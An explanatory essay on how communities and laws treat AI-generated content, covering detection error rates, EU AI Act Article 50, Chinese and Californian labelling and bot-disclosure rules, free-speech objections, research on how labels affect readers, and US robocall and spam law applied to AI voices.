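Moderators who judge quality directly also make mistakes, and often more of them. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave about 880 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept about 23 percent of them. The organisers estimated that repeating the review would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. By comparison, a 1 percent error rate for a text detector looks very low.

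The comparison is misleading, though, because the detector detects AI authorship rather than poor quality, and even a mediocre reviewer would judge quality more accurately. In the first version of the 10,000-post example, only 70 percent of the posts that a perfect detector flags are poor. In the second version, 20 percent are.

Quality is also easier to judge in some cases than in others. NeurIPS committees must decide which sound papers are important, and reasonable people differ about that. Wikipedia editors can much more easily settle whether a source contains the claim that an article attributes to it, though finding and reading the source takes time. Even so, when Wiki Education proposed deleting several articles that it considered wholly unreliable, other editors reversed the proposal. On Stack Overflow, users can often test an answer by running the code. The case for using AI authorship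 as a proxy for poor quality is therefore stronger where quality is a matter of taste than where somebody can check it.

People without software are not especially good at recognising AI authorship. Wikipedia's AI Cleanup guide cites research in which heavy users of language models were right about 90 percent of the time. If such a person checked 100 articles, ten of them AI-generated, and was equally accurate with both kinds, they would correctly identify nine AI-generated articles and wrongly flag nine human-written ones. Half of their accusations would be false. People who use a button to report that a post seems like AI slop risk making the same mistake.

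### Communities that want human work

Some communities exclude AI-generated content, regardless of its average quality, because they want work made by people. A marathon bars bicycles even though they are faster, because the event is about running. Similarly, Medium describes itself as a place for "human storytelling", and a reader who wants that will not be satisfied by an excellent story from a model.

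Stack Overflow has a reason of this kind alongside its original one. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* reports that Stack Overflow's help page says users expect answers by people. Stack Exchange, the network it belongs to, has a similar policy for MathOverflow, where research mathematicians ask each other questions. The reason given is that they want an actual expert's opinion, which applies even if the model's proof is correct.

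Ellia Lebleu, a volunteer who helps clean up AI text on Wikipedia, defends its ban partly as a way to preserve what IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) calls a "purely human-written corpus". Such a corpus could be valuable to language model developers as well as readers. DevClass cites Rice University research that found that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose quality or diversity unless they also receive enough fresh human data. But Wikipedia has not been purely human-written since at least 2002, when a program called rambot turned census data into short articles about a great many American towns. Editors have been improving those articles ever since. The guideline itself gives only violations of content policy as a reason for the ban.

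If a community bans AI-generated content because it values human authorship itself, the ban no longer uses authorship as a proxy for quality. It doesn't become over-inclusive when models improve, and the 3,200 good posts in the second version of the example are what the community chose to exclude. This defence is more durable but also more demanding, because the community has to decide how much help from a model still leaves the work human, and it should want human work from its owners too. Snap continues to recommend videos edited with its own AI tools, and Stack Exchange has experimented with AI answers despite the ban on its largest site.

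Such a preference is also easier to justify in a specialised community than in a search engine, because a search engine would impose it on people who only want a fact, such as the length of a trail.

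## The audience's interest in knowing

A community that wants only human work can refuse everything else. Most audiences are less strict and will read a machine's text or talk to a program, but they want to know when they are doing so, even if the content is harmless and good. Suppose a woman spends an hour every evening consoling a widower she met in an online support group. If the widower turns out to be a program, she has been deceived about something important, even if every message she received was kind.

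Sarah Fisher, who defended technology-neutral content rules with Howard and Kira, argued for labels in a separate 2024 article, *Something AI Should Tell You*. She says that being able to recognise synthetic content serves people's epistemic interests in forming accurate beliefs and their expressive interests in communicating with others. In her view, these interests together justify a duty to label such content in public forums, and platforms should enforce that duty.

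A restaurant review is evidence about the food only if somebody ate there. A council learns something about the neighbourhood from forty letters against a new road if forty residents wrote them, but very little if one resident had a model write them all. The woman in the support group has an expressive interest, since she gave her time and sympathy believing that a person was receiving them.

One objection to labels is that people have always used other people's words. Politicians read out speeches that their staff wrote, and nobody labels the speeches. One reply is that a politician who delivers a speech adopts it and has to answer for it. This is a good reply, but it also limits the argument for labels. If a speech needs no label because the politician answers for it, a person who checks and adopts a model's text may not owe readers a label either.

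Wanting to know something also doesn't by itself create a right to know it. Some readers would like to know an author's religion, but the author may refuse to tell them. The case for disclosure is therefore strongest where AI origin changes what the audience can reasonably conclude or how they would behave, as with the review and the widower, and weaker for a table of trail distances.

Someone can accept all this and still oppose bans on AI-generated content. Telling people that a model wrote something satisfies their interest in knowing and lets them decide whether to read it. A ban takes that decision away from people who would have been happy to read it. Food law similarly requires manufacturers to declare peanuts but lets them sell foods that contain them.

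A duty to label AI-generated content depends on how the content was made, so anyone who accepts it has to give up complete technology neutrality. Fisher and colleagues can accept it consistently, because their argument for neutrality is about removing harmful posts. But labelling can become more like a ban if platforms use the label as a reason to hide the content. On Snapchat, for example, a creator who declares that a video is AI-generated loses any chance of having it recommended.

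### What Article 50 requires

The most extensive disclosure rule is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises it as requiring transparency about AI rather than restricting AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, approved on July 20, 2026, explain the article in detail. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

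Article 50 divides its duties between *providers*, who develop an AI system and put it on the market under their own name, and *deployers*, who use one professionally. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a newspaper that writes summaries with it is a deployer.

The first duty requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. This covers customer-service chatbots, voice assistants, AI companions and AI bots on social networks. Providers must give notice no later than the first interaction. A line in the terms of use is not enough, and neither is calling the program an "assistant", since a human could have that title too. The guidelines also require the system to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

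Providers can skip the notice if the AI's nature is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission reads this exception as covering only cases with "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant sold only to professional programmers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot open to the public doesn't. Systems that the law authorises for investigating crime, such as an AI undercover agent, are also exempt.

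The second duty requires providers to mark AI-generated or AI-manipulated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and to provide a way to detect the mark. It exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the user's input. The guidelines also exclude computer code and very short outputs such as single words. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as is technically feasible. This limit is important because people can easily remove marks.

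A third duty, to tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric features, has little to do with content.

Finally, deployers must visibly label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If the owner of the trail site illustrated a page with an invented but realistic picture of a spring, the picture would probably need a label, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, the deployer can put the label where it does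 not spoil the work.

The duty to label does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, even if they post the resulting deepfakes on social media. An unpaid supporter who fakes a recording of a rival candidate therefore does not have to label it, although the provider of the tool must still mark the file. Online platforms that only host other people's content have no duty under Article 50 either, though the Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels.

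Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, and lists marking deceptively realistic images, audio and video as one measure. The Commission points out that this provision applies whatever technology someone used. It would cover the looped clip of President Biden if viewers could mistake the clip for the truth. Article 50, which applies to people who use AI, would not cover it because nobody made it with AI.

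### Dates, fines and the code of practice

Most of Article 50 applied from August 2, 2026, including to older systems, though nobody has to label deepfakes made before that date. But providers of generative systems already on the market had until December 2 to start marking their output. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a ban on tools for making intimate deepfakes took effect the same day. Companies that breach Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

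On June 10, 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, drawn up by independent experts, that gives companies a recognised way to comply. Munch (2026) summarises the commitments in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Providers that sign the code promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can, to offer a detection tool, and to test both before releasing a system. Deployers that sign it promise to place an icon or label where people will notice it.

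According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed by November 18, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. In August, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its model Claude, and that experts rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse. An organisation that has not signed can comply in other ways, but the Commission expects it to explain how, and authorities will probably ask it for more information.

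### A label for text that nobody checked

The duty to label covers AI-generated text only if it is published to inform the public about a matter of public interest, such as politics, health, consumer safety or public services. An AI-generated fantasy novel needs no visible label, and neither does a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user.

An article on a public matter needs no label, even if AI wrote all of it, provided that a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it, and that a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission interprets both conditions strictly. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, which includes checking facts. Correcting the grammar or having another AI do the review is not enough. Whoever is responsible should publish their identity and contact details where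 readers can easily find them. The exemption no longer applies if a model makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text.

Suppose the trail site's 5,000 AI-written pages report closures and dangers, so that they count as matters of public interest. A knowledgeable person who spent ten minutes checking each page would need about 833 hours, or 21 working weeks. The owner could then publish the pages under a named editor without any label. If nobody checked the pages, each would need a label.

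Accountability therefore matters more than authorship in deciding which AI-written articles need a label. But the rule applies only where a model wrote or altered the text and no responsible person vouches for it, so an article that a person wrote and nobody checked needs no label, though it may be just as unreliable. A fully technology-neutral rule would make every publisher state whether somebody had checked an article. That would be more useful to readers who care about accuracy, but it would impose a new duty even on bloggers who have never used AI.

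The exemption also makes sense given the comparison with speechwriters. A newspaper that checks an AI-generated article and takes responsibility for it has adopted the words, as a politician adopts a speech. But the exemption does not satisfy a reader who wants to read human prose. That reader cannot tell a checked AI article from one a journalist wrote, unless the hidden mark survives and the reader looks for it.

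Deepfakes have no such exemption. A newspaper must label an AI-generated photograph of a protest even if an editor has verified that it shows the protest exactly as witnesses described it. This difference is reasonable. The truth of a sentence doesn't depend on who wrote it, but people treat a photograph as a record of what a camera captured, and checking an invented picture can't make it one.

### China and California

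China's labelling rules require much more of platforms. The country's internet regulator and three other government bodies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025, and the rules took effect on September 1. Services must add visible or audible labels to many kinds of AI-generated content, including text, and put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it.

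Chinese platforms must then check what users upload. If the metadata shows that a file is AI-generated, the platform labels it AI-generated. If there is no metadata but the user declares AI use, the platform labels the file as possibly AI-generated. If the platform only detects traces of AI, it labels the file as suspected. These three levels convey uncertainty better than a single label, although the "suspected" label may still bother people who made the work themselves. A user can ask a service for a file without a visible label, but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months.

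California's AI Transparency Act, adopted in 2024, is narrower. It applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure, let users add a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment postponed the start from January 1 to August 2, 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply. From 2027, the amendment also requires large platforms to show users the origin data that files carry, and from 2028 it places duties on makers of cameras and other recording devices.

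| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2, 2026; marking by older systems from December 2, 2026 | September 1, 2025 | August 2, 2026, under the 2025 amendment |
| Hidden marks | All four kinds of content | All four kinds of content | Images, video and audio |
| Visible labels | Deepfakes and unchecked public-interest text | Many kinds of AI-generated content | At the user's choice |
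| Private users | Exempt from labelling | Must declare AI-generated posts | No duty to label |
| Platforms that host content | Encouraged to preserve marks | Must check for marks and add labels | Must show origin data from 2027 |

The three laws reflect different ideas of what audiences are entitled to know. The Chinese rules treat AI origin as something everyone should see. California makes the information available to people who look for it. The European Union requires visible labels only where it expects people to be misled if they don't know that content is AI-generated. This approach best fits the argument from epistemic interests.

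### California's bot law, element by element

California also has a law about accounts, which it passed in 2018 and which took effect on July 1, 2019. People often describe it as a requirement that bots identify themselves, but it is much narrower. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which would have amended the law, sets out its wording. Someone breaks the law only if all of these are true:

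1. The person uses a bot, meaning an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person".
2. The bot communicates or interacts online with someone in California.
3. The person using it intends to mislead that someone about its artificial identity.
4. The purpose is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication.
5. The deception is meant to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

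Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot avoids liability.

A court could treat the third and fourth elements as separate requirements, though they may sound alike. Suppose a program poses as Mary from Houston and truthfully tells Californians how a candidate voted on a tax bill. It misleads them about who is speaking but arguably not about the content, so a judge who required both might find no violation. Soon after the law took effect, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, published an essay noting that the law's wording should make clear whether there is one intent requirement or two.

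The essay also praised the law for targeting platforms with at least ten million monthly American visitors. That threshold is part of the definition of "online platform", a term the prohibition does not use. The prohibition covers bots "online", which the law defines as any public-facing website or application. On a plain reading, a deceptive sales bot on a small forum also breaks the law.

The law applies only to deception for a particular purpose, so it is closer to an abuse-based rule than its title suggests. But it is not technology-neutral, because a salesman who poses as a satisfied customer without automation does not break it. California's general laws on unfair business practices and false advertising can cover his case.

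Assembly Bill 410 would have replaced this narrow prohibition with a general duty. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to make sure that it disclosed that it was a bot when it first contacted a person, answered truthfully when asked, and did not try to mislead people about its identity. This duty would have applied regardless of the user's intent or whether the communication concerned a sale or an election. The bill covered only bots that a reasonable person could take for a human, and it set a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation.

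The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *AB 410* (2025), quotes the bill's author, Assembly Member Wilson, as saying that people have "a right to know who—or what" they are interacting with online. The California State Association of Psychiatrists supported the bill, while Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, opposed it. A committee held the bill back on August 29, 2025. But that October, California adopted a requirement, in effect since January 2026, that operators of companion chatbots give notice if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking the chatbot was human.

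A few cases show how differently the rules work.

| Account | 2018 law | AB 410 as drafted | Article 50, first duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI program poses as Mary and lies to sell a product | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| An AI program poses as a widower in a support group and sells nothing | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| An employee poses as Mary by hand | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
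| A person reviews a chatbot's replies and posts them by hand | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| A simple program posts river levels under the name River Levels | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The second row is the best argument for a broader law. In 2018 legislators were mainly thinking of spam and Russian interference. Few programs then could keep up the widower's side of a conversation for a week, but many can now. The fourth row shows a gap in all three rules, none of which requires a person who reads and sends each message to disclose that a model wrote it.

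### Free-speech objections to bot disclosure

Bot disclosure laws met serious objections from the start. *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) identified three problems with them under the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. These problems arise even though requiring disclosure seems harmless, since it neither silences anyone nor reveals who is behind the account.

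The first is a poor fit between the laws and their stated goals. Legislators worried about electoral manipulation and consumer fraud, but a duty to label every bot would also cover jokes, poetry and art. Lamo and Calo give the example of a harmless bot that finds every mention of a disputed scene in *Star Wars* and replies that Han Solo shot first. The Knight essay adds that some artists rely on the audience not knowing whether an account is human, so a label would destroy their work.

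Disclosure rules could also threaten anonymity. When someone reports an account as an undeclared bot, its owner may have to prove that a person runs it, and the easiest proof is a name and an identity document. Having to provide these could endanger dissidents, victims of domestic violence and others with good reasons to hide their identity.

Lamo and Calo also warned that disclosure laws would provide "a scaffolding for censorship" by private companies and foreign governments. The Knight essay gives the example of an early version of California's bill, which would have made platforms accept reports of suspected bots and decide within 72 hours whether to label or remove each account. Platforms that face penalties for leaving accounts up tend to give in to complaints, as they have under a similar system for copyright. People could have used the procedure to silence opponents, but fortunately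 legislators dropped it.

The essay therefore argues for a narrow law that defines bots precisely, applies only where they do harm, and avoids enforcement procedures that people can abuse. A definition based on automation alone would cover holiday auto-replies, scheduled posts and the voice-to-text software that some disabled people depend on. The essay suggests the 2018 law as a possible template because it avoids most of these mistakes, and accepts that some bots will go unlabelled as a result.

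The objection that a general disclosure duty is a poor fit assumed that the goal was to prevent fraud and electoral manipulation. If the goal is to let people know whether they are talking to a person, the duty fits almost perfectly. The remaining question is whether that goal is important enough to justify compelling speech. The case for compelling it is stronger now that programs can sustain friendships, though no stronger for the *Star Wars* bot. AB 410 would have partly addressed this by covering only bots that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, but artists who want their bots to be mistaken for humans would still have had to disclose.

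The rules on bots also fit covert campaigns poorly, and the fit has become worse. The operators of these campaigns are the least likely to obey, and they can increasingly use AI without automating an account. None of the rules, for example, would have required the Iranian operators who wrote as invented journalists to disclose anything to their readers.

The objection about anonymity depends on who has the duty. Under Article 50, the provider has to build disclosure into the system, so authorities can test the product without asking any account holder to prove anything. Credentials that prove someone is a person without revealing a name would help too, though few sites use them. But the European Commission's guidelines create a new problem by requiring AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking and buying, to disclose both that they are artificial and "the person on whose behalf they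 are acting". This is sensible when an agent signs a contract, but if authorities applied it to an agent that posts political satire, it would directly reveal the speaker's identity, which even the broad American bills did not do. Article 50 itself requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI, so a court could reject the wider reading.

The warning about censorship looks more justified now than it did in 2019. Systems for marking, detecting and labelling AI content now exist on a large scale, and whoever controls a platform can use them to hide the content they identify. Snap already demotes wholly AI-generated videos, and LinkedIn collects users' reports of suspected slop. These are the companies' own choices, not government censorship. But a law that forced platforms to act on such reports would repeat the mistake in California's early draft. People are bad at telling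 who is a bot, and they would often report the accounts of people they dislike.

Narrow drafting protects speech, but the 2018 law's limits now leave out some of the most personal deceptions. A law could keep the protections for speech and still apply beyond sales and elections, for instance by requiring a program to answer truthfully when someone sincerely asks whether it is human. The program posing as a widower in the support group would then have to tell the truth when asked, and the artist's program would not have to disclose anything before then.

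### What labels do to readers

The argument for labels depends on people using them well. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (2024). In two experiments with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain, labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. It appeared whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written it.

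Labels therefore reduced belief in true statements. If a health agency labels an accurate AI-written warning, some readers will trust it less than they should. Altay and Gilardi traced the effect to participants' mistaken assumption that a model had written the labelled headlines without human supervision. The European exemption for checked text avoids some of this harm, because labels should then appear only where that assumption is roughly correct. A label could also describe the human role, with wording such as "written by AI, checked by an editor".

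A 2025 study by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found no such effect on persuasion. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an AI had written it, some read that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change that shift, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it.

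The two results can both be right. Readers have little to judge a headline by except its source, whereas a longer message contains reasons, and learning their source does not make them better or worse. The label in the second study failed if its purpose was to protect people from machine persuasion, but it worked if people are entitled to know the source, because nearly everyone knew it and then made up their own minds.

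Disclosing a chatbot can greatly change how people respond to it. In 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues reported a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers, but disclosing the chatbot before the conversation cut purchases by almost 80 percent. Although some of these customers may have turned down a product that would have suited them, the result shows how much they cared whether they were talking to a chatbot. It also shows why a company that relies on chatbots for sales is unlikely to disclose them voluntarily.

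Other evidence is mixed. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) reviews research in which AI-written messages helped people feel heard, but less so once they learned that a machine had written them. It also cites work on cloned voices in which disclosure did not always reduce trust. Reactions seem to depend on what people wanted from the exchange, since someone looking for sympathy has more reason to mind hearing from a machine than someone asking for directions.

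Labels inform the audience only if they appear. In 2025 Indicator posted 516 AI-generated items on several large platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30 percent of them. The same year, The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. The file carried standard origin data, but only one platform told users that the video was not real. Both tests took place before Article 50 applied, but the article does not directly fix platforms' failure to label, because it puts no labelling duty on those that only host content.

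Patchy labelling could also make unlabelled fakes look authentic. The Oversight Board worried about this in the Biden case. A study Wu and colleagues cite found no such effect for unlabelled misinformation, but it tested labels about the reliability of news, not about AI. People who come to expect a label on every AI-generated video could react differently.

### When self-disclosure raises quality

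Labels also affect what people produce. Wu and colleagues built an economic model of a platform deciding whether to require creators to disclose AI use. Each creator makes one item, either by hand or with AI. A handmade item has a quality of 1. An AI-generated item costs less to make and has a quality of *v*, which can be higher or lower than 1. Viewers value an item less when they see that it is AI-generated. The size of this drop varies between creators because audiences mind AI more in some fields than in others.

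Without a disclosure rule, the platform labels only the AI items that its imperfect detector catches. With a rule, a creator who uses AI can disclose it and accept that viewers will value the work less, or hide it and risk a penalty and a further loss of trust. This makes using AI less attractive, so some creators go back to working by hand. Whether that improves quality depends on which method produces better work.

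The figures below come from the model's formulas, using its own illustrative settings. Making an item by hand costs 0.5, the platform keeps 30 percent of revenue, and the detector is right 60 percent of the time. The figures also assume that AI halves the cost of making an item.

| Quality of AI items | Share made with AI, no disclosure rule | Share made with AI, disclosure rule | Average quality, no disclosure rule | Average quality, disclosure rule |
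|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 33% | 20% | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 1.2 | 77% | 46% | 1.15 | 1.09 |

Disclosure discourages AI-generated items, so it raises average quality when they are worse than handmade ones and lowers it when they are better. In both cases the platform sets the penalty for hiding AI use high enough that nobody does it, so all AI content carries a label.

The platform earns more with the disclosure rule in both rows, even the one where quality falls. Its revenue depends on how much viewers value an item after seeing the label, and the rule discourages the creators whose audiences mind AI most. More generally, Wu and colleagues find that a platform profits from requiring disclosure only when AI's quality and cost savings are both moderate. If AI becomes good enough, the platform does better without the rule. Creators as a group always lose from it, because they absorb the loss when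 viewers value items labeled as AI less.

The model gives no value to knowing how content was made for its own sake. Its measure of quality treats preferring a handmade song to a technically better generated one as a mistake, although viewers may value the song precisely because a person made it. If so, part of the fall from 1.15 to 1.09 is not a loss to viewers, because they are getting more of what they want. For content such as safety warnings, the fall would be a real loss.

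The model also assumes that disclosure is all or nothing. A creator who uses AI to remove noise from a recording gets the same label as one who generates the whole song, and viewers discount both works equally. A platform could reduce that loss by exempting minor edits, as the European marking duty does, or by letting creators describe what they used AI for.

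## Laws on automated calls, bulk e-mail, fake reviews and intimate images

A recorded advertisement interrupts dinner even if it is labeled as a recording, so in 1991 the US Congress went further than disclosure and required callers to get consent before using certain machines. In 2003 it took the opposite approach to junk e-mail and regulated deceptive advertising, regardless of how the sender wrote or sent it. Both laws are old enough to show how well each kind of rule works as technology changes.

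### Diallers and recorded voices

Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), codified in the U.S. Code as *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, a caller needs the recipient's prior consent, except in an emergency, to call a mobile phone using either an automatic dialler or "an artificial or prerecorded voice". For home landlines, the consent requirement applies only to calls that use such a voice.

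Someone who sues doesn't have to prove that the call was false, offensive or even commercial. Each unlawful call costs the caller $500, or the recipient's actual loss if that is greater, and a court can triple the sum for a deliberate violation. A company that plays a recording to 10,000 people without consent could therefore owe $5 million to $15 million.

Congress justified the voice rule by finding that people considered automated calls a nuisance and an invasion of privacy "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". If that is right, people object to automated calls even when the message is harmless, so automation is not a proxy for a bad message. The consent requirement still allows calls people want, such as a dentist's recorded reminders to patients who have agreed to them.

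The law restricts automated calls regardless of their message, which has helped it in court. In 2015 Congress exempted calls to collect debts owed to the federal government from the ban. Political consultants who wanted to call voters' mobile phones sued, arguing that the law now favoured one subject over others. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court agreed that the exemption violated the First Amendment, but struck out only that exemption and kept the ban.

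### How the dialler definition narrowed

The dialler rule has aged badly. It defines a dialler as equipment that can store or produce numbers to call "using a random or sequential number generator", and then dial them. In 1991 such machines were a particular problem because they could ring emergency lines at random or tie up every line of a business with sequential numbers.

In 2014 Noah Duguid began receiving texts from Facebook warning that someone had tried to log in to his account, though he had never had one. He couldn't stop the messages, so he sued, arguing that Facebook's system was a dialler because it stored numbers and texted them automatically. Facebook replied that its system didn't generate numbers at random or in sequence.

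In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court had to decide whether the words about a number generator applied to both "store" and "produce" or only to "produce". It applied them to both. The justices compared the wording to a teacher's rule that students must not "complete or check" homework using homework-help websites, which nobody would read as a ban on completing homework at all. Under Duguid's reading, almost every modern mobile phone would also have counted as a dialler, since phones store numbers and can dial them, and an owner who set up an automatic text reply could have owed $500.

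Duguid had warned that number generators were a "senescent technology" and proposed that the test should instead be whether a device could dial without human intervention. The Court replied that it could not update the statute for modern technology. The dialler rule therefore generally does not cover a telemarketer whose software calls two million numbers from a purchased list, although these calls disturb as many people as calls to generated numbers would.

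Political campaigns had already found a way round Duguid's proposed test by using platforms on which a volunteer presses a button to send each prepared text. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, accepted that such a platform was not a dialler if a person had to send every message. But a volunteer can send thousands of texts a day this way, and voters can't tell them from texts sent automatically.

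### AI voices under a law from 1991

The voice rule has adapted much better. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call from an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urging them not to vote in the state's primary. Less than three weeks later, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the TCPA because no person is speaking the words. The FCC refused any exception for systems that claim to be as good as a live agent. It conceded that some AI calls neither deceive nor annoy anyone, but said consumers could choose for themselves whether to receive them.

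No one who commented on the question opposed this reading. But the Supreme Court has since weakened the FCC's authority to settle what the TCPA means. In June 2025 it held 6–3, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, that trial courts must interpret the statute for themselves while giving the FCC's view "appropriate respect". The case concerned fax advertisements. The FCC had decided that the TCPA did not cover those received through an online service, and lower courts had treated that decision as binding. According to a Harvard Law Review comment, also titled *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp* (2025), an FCC order can now stand while a court adopts a conflicting interpretation.

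The FCC's ruling on AI voices will probably survive, because it depends mainly on the ordinary meaning of "artificial". One appeals court had read the word the same way before the FCC did, but only in a passing remark that later courts need not follow. In *Trim v. Reward Zone USA LLC*, Judge Smith (2023) described an artificial voice as a sound resembling a human voice "that is originated by artificial intelligence". The case was about marketing texts, so the court only had to decide whether a silent text message has a voice, and it said it didn't need to define "artificial".

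The law is less settled when a call mixes people and machines. If software changes a live agent's accent, a person is still speaking the words, so the FCC's reason may not apply. It is also less clear how the law treats a call that a human opens and then hands over to an AI. Burr & Forman's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call* describes an October 2025 decision that a recording played after a live operator had opened the call did not break the law. In January 2026 a federal appeals court likewise held that the TCPA regulates how someone makes or initiates a call, according to Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026). The court found no violation in a Republican National Committee text containing a video that recipients had to press to play. A telemarketer could try to exploit these decisions by paying someone to say one sentence before an AI takes over.

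Courts now interpret the law independently, so they can disagree, as they have about text messages. Orrick's *Seventh Circuit holds texts are not ‘telephone calls’* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an appeals court held that people who keep getting marketing texts after asking a company to stop cannot sue under a provision about "telephone calls". In a case Orrick described in May, another court allowed such a suit against a dealership under the same provision.

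### Deceptive calls and political calls

The FCC later fined the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million for displaying a false caller ID with intent to cause harm, which is an offence whether the voice is human or AI-generated. Robocalls can also threaten voters without AI. One of the FCC's commissioners noted in the 2024 ruling that the agency had fined two men more than $5 million under the TCPA for robocalls meant to discourage voting in 2020.

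In August 2024 the FCC proposed a separate definition of AI-generated calls, with extra duties to tell recipients about the AI. EPIC (2024), a privacy group that favours strict limits on automated calls, argued that these duties should apply only to calls likely to deceive people about who is responsible for the call or whether they are talking to a human. The duties would then cover cloned voices and AI systems that hold conversations, while a plainly synthetic voice reading out a pharmacy's opening hours would stay under the older rules.

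On August 31, 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative economic group, asked the FCC to let political callers use recorded or AI voices in calls to mobile phones without prior consent. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) reports that the proposal includes call limits and a way to opt out, and that it was still pending on October 20. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reports the group's arguments that the current rules restrict free speech and that the change would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and improve polling.

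Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, gives a consumer group's objections to the number of calls and to possible imitations of familiar voices. These complaints are separate. Laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply to some false messages, but they wouldn't stop someone from getting ten truthful calls in one evening. An opt-out wouldn't either if each call came from a different campaign. A waiver would also make the rule depend once more on the subject of the call.

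### The CAN-SPAM Act

The CAN-SPAM Act took effect in January 2004. It covers e-mail whose main purpose is to advertise or promote something commercial, regardless of how many messages the sender sends. Senders do not need recipients' prior consent. Each message must have accurate sender information and an accurate subject line, identify itself as an advertisement, give a postal address, and offer a way to opt out. Senders must honour opt-out requests within ten business days.

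To win a case, the authorities must prove that a message was commercial and broke one of these requirements. For a misleading subject line, they must also prove that the sender knew, or should have known, that it would probably mislead people. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per message. Only regulators, state authorities and internet providers can sue, not ordinary recipients.

The law treats automation mainly as an aggravating circumstance. A sender whose messages already break the rules commits a further offence by using software to harvest addresses from websites, generate likely addresses or open many accounts. A shop that writes honest advertisements with a language model or automates its mailing list commits none of these offences.

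Congress did not have to amend the CAN-SPAM Act to cover AI-written e-mail. If a model writes 50,000 different sales pitches, each one must still identify its sender truthfully and offer an opt-out. But the act allows unwanted e-mail that meets its requirements, and critics soon called it the "You-Can-Spam Act". It also overrode stricter state laws, including a California law that would have required consent in advance. It does not cover campaign fundraising e-mails because they are not commercial, whereas the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) does cover a campaign's recorded calls.

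### How much nuisance remained

Neither law came close to ending the nuisance. Americans still receive billions of illegal robocalls every month, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*. But robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, fell from 3.4 million in the 2021 fiscal year to 1.1 million in 2024.

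The fall in complaints came after the *Duguid* ruling. Judging by complaints, losing most of the dialler rule did not lead to the "torrent of robocalls" that Duguid had predicted. Other changes may have contributed to the fall. From June 2021 large phone companies had to check that caller IDs were genuine, and in 2022 regulators told them to block the networks behind a huge number of calls about car warranties. Some people have also stopped answering unknown numbers, or stopped bothering to complain.

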